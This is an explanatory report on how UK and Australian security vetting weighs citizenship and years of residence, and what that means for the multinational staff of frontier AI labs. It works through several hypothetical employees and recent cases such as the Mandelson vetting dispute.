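# Nationality and residency rules in UK, Australian and Canadian security vetting, and the multinational staff of AI labs

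## Security clearances and the foreign-born staff of AI labs

A security clearance is a government's permission for a person to access classified material up to a stated level. Vetting covers the checks on that person and the decision that follows. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada all consider an applicant's citizenship and how many years of the applicant's life they can check, but they weigh the two differently, so the same person may qualify in one country and not in another. This is a technicality for most employers, but it matters more to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because they recruit worldwide and many of their researchers are foreign nationals or recent migrants.

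### Classified material, clearances and sponsors

Governments classify information by the damage its disclosure would do. *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists the UK's three grades. OFFICIAL covers most government information, and its compromise would cause moderate damage at most. SECRET covers material whose compromise could threaten someone's life or harm the country's security or international relations. TOP SECRET covers material whose compromise could lead to loss of life or exceptionally grave damage to the armed forces. Australia and Canada use similar scales, which also include Secret and Top Secret.

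The level of clearance depends on the job. UK departments decide which level each role needs, and United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), a unit of the Cabinet Office, runs the checks. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) does most of the vetting in Australia. Individuals cannot apply for themselves. A sponsor, which is a government body or an approved organisation, must request the clearance for a named person who will need the access. A machine-learning engineer therefore cannot get a clearance in advance to improve a CV, and a lab could not ordinarily have its whole staff vetted as a precaution.

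Most employees of private firms never go through security vetting, because they need clearances only when they handle government material. This happens, for instance, when a firm has a contract to adapt a model to SECRET documents or sends engineers to work inside a ministry. The clearances cover the people on that contract, so colleagues who train the firm's commercial models need none, however valuable those models may be.

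In the UK, Developed Vetting (DV) is the clearance for regular access to TOP SECRET material, but according to the Institute for Government it also applies to people whose roles would let them do as much damage as someone with that access. The system exists to protect government assets, and a lab's models belong to the lab, though an official could conceivably stretch this wording to cover an engineer who can copy a powerful model. So far as is publicly known, no general rule in the UK, Australia or Canada requires AI lab staff to hold clearances.

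### Citizenship, residence and character

Public discussion of clearances tends to run together three tests that exclude different people.

Officials cannot observe loyalty, so they use citizenship as a proxy for it. They treat a legal tie to the country as a sign of allegiance, and a legal tie to another country as a possible source of pressure or divided duty. The proxy is crude, since citizens have spied for foreign powers and many foreigners have no wish to. It is also rigid, because a person who lacks the required citizenship cannot make up for it with a spotless record, and can only naturalise or hope for an exception.

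Residence is a proxy for available records and has little to do with loyalty. Vetting officers check an applicant's own account against other sources, and most of the sources they can easily reach are domestic. The Security Check (SC), the UK clearance for regular access to SECRET material, includes searches of criminal records and Security Service (MI5) files and a review of credit and financial history. These searches return very little for somebody who arrived eighteen months ago, and officers can't easily tell whether that person has a clean history or one recorded elsewhere. Governments therefore set a residency requirement, which is how long they normally expect a person to have lived in the country so that its records can support the checks. A foreigner who stays long enough can meet this requirement, while a citizen may fall short after years abroad.

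The judgment of character comes after the nationality and residency checks. According to the Institute for Government, the UK has no set criteria for passing or failing it, and an assessor weighs everything relevant, favourable and unfavourable, against the security needs of the role, and considers how open the applicant was about anything awkward. At the DV level this involves a long interview about the applicant's personal history, including relationships and drug use, and further interviews with people who know the applicant well. Foreign connections can matter again at this stage, but as facts about the individual applicant. US arms-export rules show how a government can separate nationality from personal foreign ties. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that under these rules nationality alone does not bar a person from defence-related technical data. The rules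 permit certain transfers if the employer relies on a clearance from the host government or screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties.

Because the citizenship and residence tests come first, a person who fails one of them has not been assessed on character, though colleagues may easily assume otherwise.

The same debates often refer to a "foreign person", a category in US export law that covers anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. An employer who releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. The category depends on legal status and involves no vetting. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence is not a foreign person, but would still be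 ineligible under a rule that reserves clearances for citizens.

### Why clearances come up for labs at all

The case for vetting lab staff begins with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen weights to its own ends. Better network security helps against outsiders, but much less against employees who already have permission to access the files. To guard against that risk, states usually vet people before granting them access.

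Labs' own published plans have not covered this threat well. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* refers to a five-level scale of protection, on which Security Level 2 stops opportunistic professionals but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Google DeepMind planned to reach Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo blames incentives, because a firm that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not, and a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does not hurt the firm in peacetime. According to a 2025 article in War on the Rocks, opponents of regulation argue that companies already have strong reasons of their own to avoid theft and catastrophe. That argument is stronger for theft, which hurts the owner, than for the backdoor Nevo describes.

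The labs have since taken some steps of their own. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Anthropic says it vets personnel strictly. It also told investors that job applicants with false identities had targeted it, and that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they join. The concern became more concrete in October 2026, when an OpenAI engineer was arrested over a listening device in a conference room.

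A company's vetting is weaker than a state's, however, partly for legal reasons. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer who commissions an investigative report on a worker must disclose the nature of the inquiry, obtain written consent and offer the worker a copy. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because no counterintelligence officer wants the subject to read the assessment. A government agency could keep the sensitive part of an assessment to itself and give the lab only a recommendation. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may give to willing AI companies. Such a recommendation would not amount to a clearance, since the lab would still decide who sees its own property.

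The number of people such vetting would affect depends on which jobs require it. Just Security proposes scaling it to access. Most employees would undergo a check of immigration status and watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run evaluations of weapons-related knowledge would face a closer look at their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous review. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue more generally that lab security is a public duty that Washington should not leave to private business decisions.

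According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report from December, the National Security Agency (NSA) has shared draft rules with AI companies that include US-issued clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments normally ask for clearances from private employees who do government work, and have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Under the proposal, companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep the research for Americans. One of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. Christopher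 Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

### Where lab staff come from

Company-level figures are not public, as Just Security noted in July 2026, so no one outside the companies can say what share of a frontier lab's staff is foreign-born or on a temporary visa. The available counts are partial and mostly American, and each measures something slightly different.

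*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, is the most recent large study. It covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who wrote papers for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and records where they earned their first degrees and where they now work. Fifty-seven per cent had first degrees from China, 11 percentage points more than in 2022, and 13 per cent had them from the United States. Thirty-four per cent of all the researchers worked in the United States and 41 per cent in China. Since 69 per cent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, they can make up at most about half of the researchers working in the United States. India's share of the total fell by two points.

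These numbers cover conference authors, many of whom are academics or students, and leave out a lab's engineers, security staff and managers. They also use the country of a first degree to stand for origin, whereas a vetting officer asks about citizenship. Someone with a first degree from China may since have become American or British.

The evidence on company staff is thinner. Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all 11 researchers whom Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China. These were star recruits, so the list is not a representative sample of the workforce. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, puts the share of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers born outside the United States at roughly 70 per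 cent, but that figure covers the whole local industry and includes people who became citizens decades ago.

Data on visas is patchy too. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, found in government records that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of the H-1B, the main US visa for temporary skilled workers, between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of them will have left or become permanent residents, and other employees hold other kinds of visa, so the figure doesn't show how many visa holders work there now or what share of the staff they make up. EIG, a Washington research group, identified 1,043 H-1B workers in AI across the United States for fiscal year 2024, of whom 811 had an AI-related job title and 232 had technology jobs at small AI companies. This method must miss many people, because it would not count a "software engineer" who trains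 models at Google. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that changes to immigration policy might hurt its ability to recruit and retain qualified people.

Older studies give more detail, but about a workforce that has since grown and changed. The often-repeated estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated dates from July 2023. Fry and Glennon's *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (2025) followed 1,757 people who completed AI doctorates at twenty top US universities between 2014 and 2018. Just over half had first degrees from abroad, including 20 per cent of the total from China and 8 per cent from India. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon hired especially heavily from developing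 countries in Asia, which supplied 38 to 55 per cent of their recruits from this group. Counts of this type understate the number of immigrants. A survey done for the paper found that its measure of origin had correctly labelled 98 per cent of native-born respondents but only 81 per cent of immigrants, presumably because the others had come to America before or during college.

Fry and Glennon also describe the usual legal route. A student enters on a visa that has no annual cap, may work for up to three years after a science or engineering degree, and meanwhile enters the lottery for an H-1B visa, in which about 42 per cent succeeded in fiscal year 2022. Someone who takes this route has typically lived in the United States for five years or more before joining a lab. None of these datasets records when a person entered the country, so this is the closest available evidence on time since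 arrival. Many stay for a long time. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) article on Chinese AI researchers at US institutions found that 87 of them still worked for such institutions six years later, 41 in companies.

None of the counts gives separate figures for the labs' offices in London, Canada or Australia, where the American proportions may not hold. Foreign researchers in the United States have often built up several years of American records as students, but if they move to London or Toronto, British or Canadian vetting counts those years as time abroad.

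### Employees A to E

The three countries' rules are easier to compare when applied to the same people. The five employees below are imaginary, and "host country" means whichever country is under discussion.

| Employee | Citizenship | Time in the host country | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indian | 18 months, on a work visa | Spent five years in the US for a doctorate |
| B | Chinese | Seven years | Permanent resident of the host country |
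| C | Iranian and host-country | Twelve years | Born in Iran |
| D | Host-country, by birth | Returned one year ago | Spent six of the last ten years in California |
| E | US | Three years | Holds a current US Top Secret clearance |

Employee A represents researchers who trained in America and now work elsewhere on a temporary visa, without the host country's citizenship or much of a record there. India is the second-largest foreign source in Fry and Glennon's cohort. More than 90 per cent of that cohort stayed in the United States after graduating, so onward moves like A's, to a lab in London or Toronto, are less common.

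Employee B represents staff who came from China, the largest foreign source in the same data, and settled in the host country. B has lived there long enough to accumulate seven years of tax, bank and employment records but is not a citizen, so B's results will show how much citizenship alone matters.

For Employee C, the difficulty is instead the judgment of character. C is a citizen and has lived in the host country longer than any of the other migrants, but is also a citizen of a state with which all three governments have hostile relations. The statistics barely show people like C because they record first degrees or places of birth, never second passports. Such people do exist in the industry. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) mentions that one of the founders of Databricks, a large US data and AI company, was born in Iran.

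Employee D represents returning expatriates and would not count as foreign in any dataset. There should be a fair number of people like D, since only 60 per cent of the European-trained authors in the Carnegie Endowment study worked in Europe. D has the right passport but a six-year gap in the domestic record, so D's case is the clearest test of how residence rules affect a country's own citizens.

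Employee E is one of the security specialists the labs have recently recruited. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and that OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Not all of them will have held clearances, and there are no figures for how many work outside the United States. E has already passed a demanding investigation, but a different government carried it out, for access to its own secrets. Officials in London, Canberra or Ottawa would decide whether to take it into account.

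## United Kingdom: Security Check, Developed Vetting and years of residence

British vetting guidance sets a residency requirement but no general citizenship requirement. Higher levels of clearance require longer residency, though officials can relax the requirement.

### The levels of vetting

The table lists the main clearance levels from *National security vetting*, a government guide last updated in September 2024. Each level includes the checks in the rows above it.

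| Level | What it gives access to | Checks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material; SECRET only exceptionally and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts close to public figures at risk, certain sensitive sites, information useful to terrorists | Security questionnaire, employer's records, spent convictions, MI5 records |
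| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Credit and financial history |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | Full review of finances, detailed interview, interviews with referees |

Codeword material is information that the government restricts to a named group, even among people with the right clearance.

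The BPSS is a pre-employment screen carried out by the employer. It is not a clearance, but the higher levels build on it. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), the main published statement of vetting policy, requires applicants to give a reasonable account of any time abroad that adds up to six months or more in the past three years. Employers may also ask recent arrivals for police certificates from the countries where they lived. The *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024) requires employers to confirm identity and the right to work before a vetting application starts, so a person whose visa does not cover the job cannot begin vetting.

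The CTC concerns physical closeness to possible targets more than access to secrets. A lab engineer might need one to work unescorted at a government site, but it would not entitle them to read SECRET documents there.

SC is the most widely held clearance. Like DV, it covers people who could do as much damage as someone with access to classified files, even if they never open one. It also covers people who know enough to piece together a SECRET plan. Officials decide most SC cases from records and interview an applicant only exceptionally, when a concern remains unresolved or MI5 recommends it. Someone with thin British records may therefore get no chance to fill the gaps in an interview. The Cabinet Office guidance allows checks against the criminal and security records of "relevant foreign countries" where officials consider them necessary. There is no public list of the countries whose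 answers officials trust. Their judgment about this probably matters a good deal to lab staff, since they can expect more help from the US government than from Iran's.

The UK also has two less common levels of vetting. The Enhanced Security Check adds an interview and a review of finances to SC, and the government uses it for agreed roles, such as those with access to certain information systems. Enhanced Developed Vetting is the level above DV. It applies to very few posts and includes an interview with the applicant's supervisor.

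Clearances also need periodic review. SC normally lasts up to ten years, or seven for staff of contractors without a Facility Security Clearance, which is the government's approval for a company to hold classified material on its own premises. DV holders renew their clearance at least every seven years.

### Inside Developed Vetting

DV differs from SC mainly in that officers interview people. They also examine finances much more closely. The applicant fills in a financial questionnaire on assets, debts, income and spending, including anything held jointly with a spouse or partner. The officer checks whether the applicant is in serious financial difficulty, or careless enough with money to be open to a bribe. An ordinary mortgage or student loan is not a problem if the applicant can manage the repayments. A lab employee whose wealth consists of shares in an American company, with savings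 in a bank abroad, will have more to document than the average civil servant.

The interview may last several hours. According to *DV*, the government's guidance pack for applicants, likely subjects include nationality, family, friends, travel, health, alcohol and drugs, sexual history, internet use and beliefs. Officers may ask about general political views but not about which party the applicant supports. Applicants may decline the interview, but they cannot get the clearance without it.

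Together, the referees should have known the applicant for a significant part of his or her life, so that officers can use what they say to check and complete the applicant's own account. This is harder for migrants, whose oldest friends and first employers usually live in another country. Depending on the level of clearance, officials also search police and MI5 records for the applicant's partner, recent former partners, parents and parents-in-law, and for anyone who shares the applicant's home, but they will probably find nothing on parents who have never lived in Britain.

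Much then depends on the officer's judgment. The Cabinet Office instructs assessors to keep personal and cultural bias out of their decisions, and to give weight to private circumstances only where they could expose someone to pressure or lead to a security breach. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was not convinced that assessors always did this. The Institute for Government cites the committee's finding that most vetting officers were "still white, male, and middle-aged" and that their own backgrounds shaped how they worked. UKSV has since tried to make the process less intimidating by publishing guidance and videos that explain what it asks and why.

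Officials can grant DV with "aftercare", usually an interim review of one particular risk after 18 months to two years, or with restrictions. A department might, for example, clear someone but keep them away from work on the country where their parents live. Both options are also available for SC, and they let officials clear people with foreign ties whom they would otherwise have to refuse.

### Three to ten years of residence

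The Cabinet Office puts the period of UK residence for security vetting at three to ten years, depending on the level of clearance. It adds that a lack of UK residence "in itself is not necessarily a bar". Decision-makers must consider which checks they can carry out and what information they have.

The guidance dates from May 2018, and no later edition appears to be public. It remains in use. The Foreign Office told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that it follows the Cabinet Office's controls (Beyond the Vote, *Response from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026).

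The guidance does not give a number of years for each level, so applicants have to find the figures elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Servants* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the recommended period for the CTC as the three years immediately before the application. A post that needs only the BPSS has no minimum period of residence in Britain, though it requires documents about long stays abroad. The member who asked the question had wrongly assumed that all civil service jobs required three years of continuous residence.

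The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, gives different figures. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI tells applicants that the CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten. Many defence employers quote five years for SC. AISI's two years is below the Cabinet Office's range and a year less than the minister's figure for the CTC, which is a lower clearance than SC.

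None of these figures is a legal minimum, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Cabinet Office describes what checks normally need, and each employer describes what its own department has tended to accept. A department that needs machine-learning researchers, most of whom have moved country at least once, has good reason to accept a shorter record. A defence contractor may prefer to discourage doubtful applications, since a refusal delays it by months. For planning, two years is the optimistic figure for SC and five years is the cautious one.

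It is less clear how officials count a broken period of residence. The minister's three years must come directly before the application, and AISI asks for recent residence, so having grown up in Leeds is not enough. No public rule specifies whether a DV applicant who spent six years abroad in the middle of a ten-year period must restart the count, or whether officers only have to find records for those six years. The second reading better fits the reasoning behind the requirement. If the purpose is to give officers something to check, a well-documented stay in a friendly country should count for more than an undocumented one elsewhere, and the clause about a lack of residence allows this.

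### Who can make an exception

Only government departments, agencies, the armed forces and police forces can make vetting decisions. A lab can argue that it badly needs a particular engineer on a contract, but it cannot itself waive the residency requirement.

Within government, UKSV takes the clearance decision for some of its customers, while for others it runs the checks and leaves the decision to the sponsor, according to the privacy notice in the *Change of Personal Circumstances Questionnaire*, a form for clearance holders who gain or give up a nationality. This differs from the 2018 guidance, which suggests that the department needing the clearance always decides. The official who can overlook a short residence may therefore work for UKSV or for the department, depending on which department it is.

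Few people outside government noticed this division before the dispute over Peter Mandelson. According to the timeline Keir Starmer gave Parliament as Prime Minister, reproduced by Westminster Brief, he chose Mandelson as ambassador to Washington on 18 December 2024, and vetting began five days later, after the public announcement. The UKSV officer recommended against DV, but the Foreign Office granted it.

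The UK government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) includes a blank copy of the form that UKSV officers complete. An officer rates the overall concern as low, moderate or high, then recommends approval, approval with risk management, or refusal. The publication also includes an official's note that departments had "some discretion" to go ahead despite such advice, and that the Prime Minister had not known this was possible.

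Sir Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's most senior official during the affair, denied that this was an override. In a letter excerpted by Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, he argued that the Foreign Office, like the Ministry of Defence, made its own DV decisions and that UKSV had only advised it. Evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee, published by UK Parliament, supports his account of the procedure, describing UKSV's recommendation to the Foreign Office as non-binding.

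On 17 April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV. It later extended the suspension to every department until Sir Adrian Fulford completed the review of the vetting system that the Prime Minister had asked him to carry out. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (2026) summarises the Cabinet Secretary's account of these steps, including her expectation that the review would finish within about two months.

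It has taken much longer to appear. In October the government declined to answer Parliament's recommendations on vetting until Fulford had reported, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026). His findings were still unpublished by 26 November. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), the committee's chair complained that reform had been "stuck in a holding pattern" for months. The suspension therefore still stands, as far as is publicly known.

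Mandelson's case had nothing to do with residence, but the suspension also affects applicants who have not lived in the UK long enough. Before April 2026, a department with the final say could grant clearance at its own risk to someone with only a year of British records, even if UKSV recommended refusal. It can no longer do so. The department can still sponsor the person, and UKSV can still recommend approval with risk management, so the clause about a lack of residence still applies. However, the discretion has largely moved to UKSV, which has less reason to accept the risk because it is not responsible for delivering the department's project.

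Ministers still say that the risk belongs to the department. Twelve days after the suspension, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the employing department "ultimately owns the risk" of an appointment (Cabinet Office, *Senior Civil Servants*, 2026). But a department that may not accept a risk against UKSV's advice owns it only in a limited sense, and Fulford's report will presumably have to settle the point.

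The right to appeal a vetting refusal depends on employment status. Existing staff, including contractors' employees, can appeal internally and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which makes recommendations to the department. Job candidates cannot appeal a vetting refusal. A lab employee who fails vetting for a government contract could therefore appeal, which the same person could not do as an applicant for a civil service post.

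### Where nationality comes in

UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, tells applicants that assessors may need to understand their nationality and overseas connections, particularly in countries with which the UK has "more challenging relationships". It adds that relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals. For most clearances, then, nationality is one fact the assessor weighs. It is a requirement only under separate rules about particular jobs and documents.

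The Civil Service nationality rules are the broadest of these. They have a statutory basis and govern who may become a civil servant, whether or not the post needs a clearance. AISI's short summary lists Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain (the British form of permanent residence) and settled status for EU citizens among the ways to qualify. The full rules are more detailed, and someone relying on indefinite leave alone should check them. Indian citizens have an advantage over Chinese or American citizens under these rules because India belongs to the Commonwealth. The rules do not apply to the staff of private companies, including lab employees who work on government contracts.

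The intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ recruit only British citizens, though they accept dual nationals. Other departments reserve individual posts for British citizens.

Material marked UK EYES ONLY is restricted to British nationals, so a foreign employee with DV could still have to leave the room when colleagues discuss it. Allies may also set conditions on the secrets they share, and the Cabinet Office allows departments to consider such agreements when deciding what vetting a post needs. For a lab with a multinational team, markings like UK EYES ONLY could matter more than clearance. If half the documents on a project carry one, a manager may well find it simpler to staff the project with British citizens.

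Anyone with a CTC or higher clearance must also report gaining or losing a nationality. Becoming British makes an applicant eligible for the reserved posts and for access to the restricted documents, but assessors still consider foreign ties and ask about family and travel.

### The Royal Navy's five-year rule

The Royal Navy has combined nationality and residence in a single rule. It decided to stop considering candidates from India, Pakistan and Nigeria for a clearance until they had lived in the UK for at least five years. The Ministry of Defence's *Release of Information* (2021) describes the rule in reply to a July 2021 freedom of information request, which asked why the Home Office had decided to deny clearances to Navy candidates from those countries. The reply states that the Navy, not the Home Office, made the decision.

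The Ministry gave lack of UK residence as the reason. The government had dropped a separate residence condition for immigration purposes in November 2018, but the vetting requirement remained. Candidates could not appeal. Once they had completed five years of residence, the Navy would judge each case on its merits. The policy was neither temporary nor permanent, and the Ministry attributed it to "several factors" that it did not name.

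Residence alone does not explain why the letter concerns three countries, because a recruit who arrived from Canada last month has no more British records than one who arrived from Nigeria. The Navy may have found it harder to get reliable answers from the authorities in those three countries, which would fit the Cabinet Office's emphasis on what officials can check. It may also have received many applications from them, or had a security concern it preferred not to discuss. There is no evidence in the letter that favours any of these explanations, and no information about how the Navy treated applicants from elsewhere. Whether such a rule complies with the Equality Act is a separate question.

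For lab staff, the letter mainly shows how far a sponsor's discretion extends. National guidance allows exceptions in the applicant's favour, but a sponsor can also decline to start vetting for a whole group until its members reach a fixed number of years of residence, which excludes them without their ever failing vetting. The letter is five years old, and there is no public confirmation that the Navy still applies the rule.

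### The AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the closest thing the British government has to a frontier lab's research department. It competes with the labs for the same people, so its hiring terms show how the rules work for an employer that wants foreign researchers.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Candidates for other roles, such as policy and operations, must meet the Civil Service nationality rules. A Chinese machine-learning researcher who has just arrived on a work visa could therefore join a technical team but might not be eligible for an operations role. The law allows ministers to certify exceptions for foreigners with exceptional qualifications, and AISI presumably relies on that power or something similar.

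AISI does not require vetting for every post. Its *Expression of Interest*, a technical listing, requires the BPSS, expresses a "strong preference" for people eligible for the CTC, and mentions higher clearances only as exceptions that the advert would identify. This preference puts recent arrivals at a disadvantage, though it does not bar them. A candidate with six months in Britain may lose to an equally good one with three years, even though neither has been vetted.

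AISI also advertises access to several frontier models before their release. It does not specify which staff get that access or what clearance they hold, so this does not show that people with only a baseline check handle the most sensitive systems. But the government has not made SC a general condition of working at AISI, even though the institute has access to unreleased models. An official who wanted to require SC for everyone at a private lab would have to explain why the government requires less of its own researchers.

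AISI gives a ten-year residence figure for DV, but one job listing put the requirement at about five years. No public source explains the difference. The sponsor for that post may have been willing to accept a shorter record, which the Cabinet Office guidance permits, or whoever wrote the listing may have used the five years that employers often quote for SC. Ten years is the safer assumption, since it matches both AISI's general advice and the top of the Cabinet Office's range. A candidate with five or six years would do well to ask before applying.

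The gap between SC and DV matters more at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, where some posts require DV. The Turing is a charity, so its staff are not civil servants and the Civil Service nationality rules do not apply to them. But for a DV post it may still have to turn away a researcher who moved to the UK four years ago, because DV normally requires ten years of British records. AISI avoids this problem for much of its technical work by not requiring DV.

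### Employees A to E under the British rules

The next table applies the residence figures to the five imaginary employees, assuming that a sponsor has requested the clearance and that all five stay in the UK. "Now" means only that the person already meets the usual residence period, and assessors could still refuse clearance.

| Employee | SC at two years (AISI's figure) | SC at five years (common in defence) | DV at ten years |
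|---|---|---|---|
| A: Indian, 18 months in the UK | In six months | In three and a half years | In eight and a half years |
| B: Chinese, seven years | Now | Now | In three years |
| C: British and Iranian, twelve years | Now | Now | Now |
| D: British, back for one year | In one year | In four years | In nine years, if the count restarts |
| E: American, three years | Now | In two years | In seven years |

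Employee A can pass the BPSS now, with a police certificate or similar evidence covering the time in America, but will probably have to wait for SC. The wait would be only six months at a sponsor that follows AISI's practice, and the American years may help because US records are relatively easy to obtain. If the contract came from the Royal Navy and the Navy applied its 2021 policy to contractors, A's Indian citizenship would delay SC until the five-year mark, regardless of the American records. A cannot get DV for most of a decade.

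Employee B has enough years of British records to meet any of the usual figures for SC, and Chinese citizenship is not a formal bar. The decision would depend on whether B has close relatives in China, how often B travels there, any link to state bodies, and how openly B discusses all this. Officials could grant SC with restrictions, or refuse it if they thought the Chinese authorities could put pressure on B through the family, since susceptibility to pressure is one of the published grounds for refusal. No public figures show how often Chinese citizens succeed. B would need three more years of residence for DV, which would involve the same questions in an interview. Even with DV, B could not see material reserved for British nationals.

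Employee C has lived in Britain for twelve years, which satisfies every version of the residence test, and as a British citizen can also apply for most reserved posts. Only C, of the five, can expect officials to consider a DV application now in the ordinary way, though it might be a difficult one. The officer will want to know about relatives in Iran, visits, property and the use of an Iranian passport. None of this leads automatically to refusal, and C has a realistic prospect of SC if the remaining ties to Iran are slight.

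Employee D has the shortest recent residence in the UK, six months less than A. Read literally, AISI's advice would make D, a citizen by birth, wait another year for SC. But D has a better case for an exception than A, because officers can find British records from before the move to California and ask for American ones for the six years away. A sensible sponsor would put D forward for SC at once and let UKSV decide what it can check. DV is much less certain, because D spent so much of the ten-year period abroad and there is no published rule on how to count that time.

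For Employee E, three years of residence should be enough for SC at AISI but not at an employer that requires five. E's American clearance does not convert into a British one. The Cabinet Office guidance provides for departments and police forces to accept each other's clearances, though the new department may review the case, but it makes no similar provision for clearances from foreign governments. The American clearance is still useful as evidence, because British officials could ask the US government to confirm the result of its investigation. That might persuade a sponsor to seek DV well before E reaches ten years of residence, although E would still be excluded from posts and documents reserved for British nationals.

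A researcher who arrives in London in December 2026 with no earlier British record could start work on OFFICIAL material as soon as the employer completes the BPSS. They could expect to qualify for SC in December 2028 on AISI's two-year figure, or in December 2031 on the more cautious five-year figure, and for DV in December 2036. The vetting then adds weeks or months.

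## Australia: citizenship and a checkable background, from Baseline to Positive Vetting

British guidance counts years of residence and has no general citizenship requirement. Australia requires every applicant, even for the lowest clearance, to be a citizen with a checkable background, meaning a life history that the vetting agency can verify over a set number of years. Applicants may have spent those years abroad, as long as the agency can check them, so an Australian who came home from San Francisco last year can apply at once. An engineer with Chinese citizenship is ineligible, even after living in Sydney for seven years.

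### The four levels

AGSVA vets people for the federal government, the defence industry and some state and territory agencies. The table combines the figures in AGSVA's *Security Clearance Applicant Guide Book* with the note on temporary access in its *Classification levels*.

| Level | Classified material it opens | Years of history | Minimum referees | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Up to PROTECTED | 5 | 1 | Every 15 years |
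| Negative Vetting 1 (NV1) | Up to SECRET; TOP SECRET temporarily in some circumstances | 10 | 2 | Every 10 years |
| Negative Vetting 2 (NV2) | Up to TOP SECRET | 10 | 2 | Every 7 years |
| Positive Vetting (PV) | Up to TOP SECRET, including some caveated and codeword material | Since age 16, or 10 if that is longer | 5 | Every 7 years |

PROTECTED is the lowest of Australia's security classifications, one step below SECRET. A caveat further restricts who may see a document, for example to people of certain nationalities.

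Higher clearance levels require more checks. According to AGSVA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), applicants for NV1 and above must have an assessment by the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service. Those for NV2 and above must also have an interview, and those for PV must also have a psychological assessment. AGSVA can add any of these checks at a lower level if it needs to clarify something.

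The period for PV depends on the applicant's age. A 40-year-old must account for 24 years, while a 22-year-old must go back ten years, to the age of 12. This covers addresses, jobs, education and foreign travel, and the referees must between them have known the applicant throughout. According to AGSVA's website, PV applicants need documents only for the last ten years of addresses and jobs, but according to the guide book they need them back to the age of 16. For travel at Baseline, the period is five years on the website and ten in the guide book. Applicants would be wise to prepare for the longer period in both cases.

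### Positive Vetting gives way to an ASIO clearance

The government is phasing PV out. The change began with a bill that gave ASIO the job of vetting people from outside its own ranks and issuing a new clearance called Top Secret-Privileged Access (TS-PA). Ferris (2023) summarised the bill for members of Parliament in *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill 2023*, and Brookes reported in *ASIO assumes control of government’s top security vetting* that it passed without opposition. ASIO argued that central control would make vetting stronger and more consistent, and warned that foreign agents were "trying to work their way into government".

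PV was inconsistent because several bodies could issue it. An amendment recorded in *PSPF Release 2024*, the 2024 edition of the government's Protective Security Policy Framework, still allowed the foreign intelligence service, the foreign ministry and the Office of National Intelligence to issue or renew it. Mel Flett, AGSVA's assistant secretary for vetting, said each agency had done PV "a little differently", which slowed people down when they moved between agencies.

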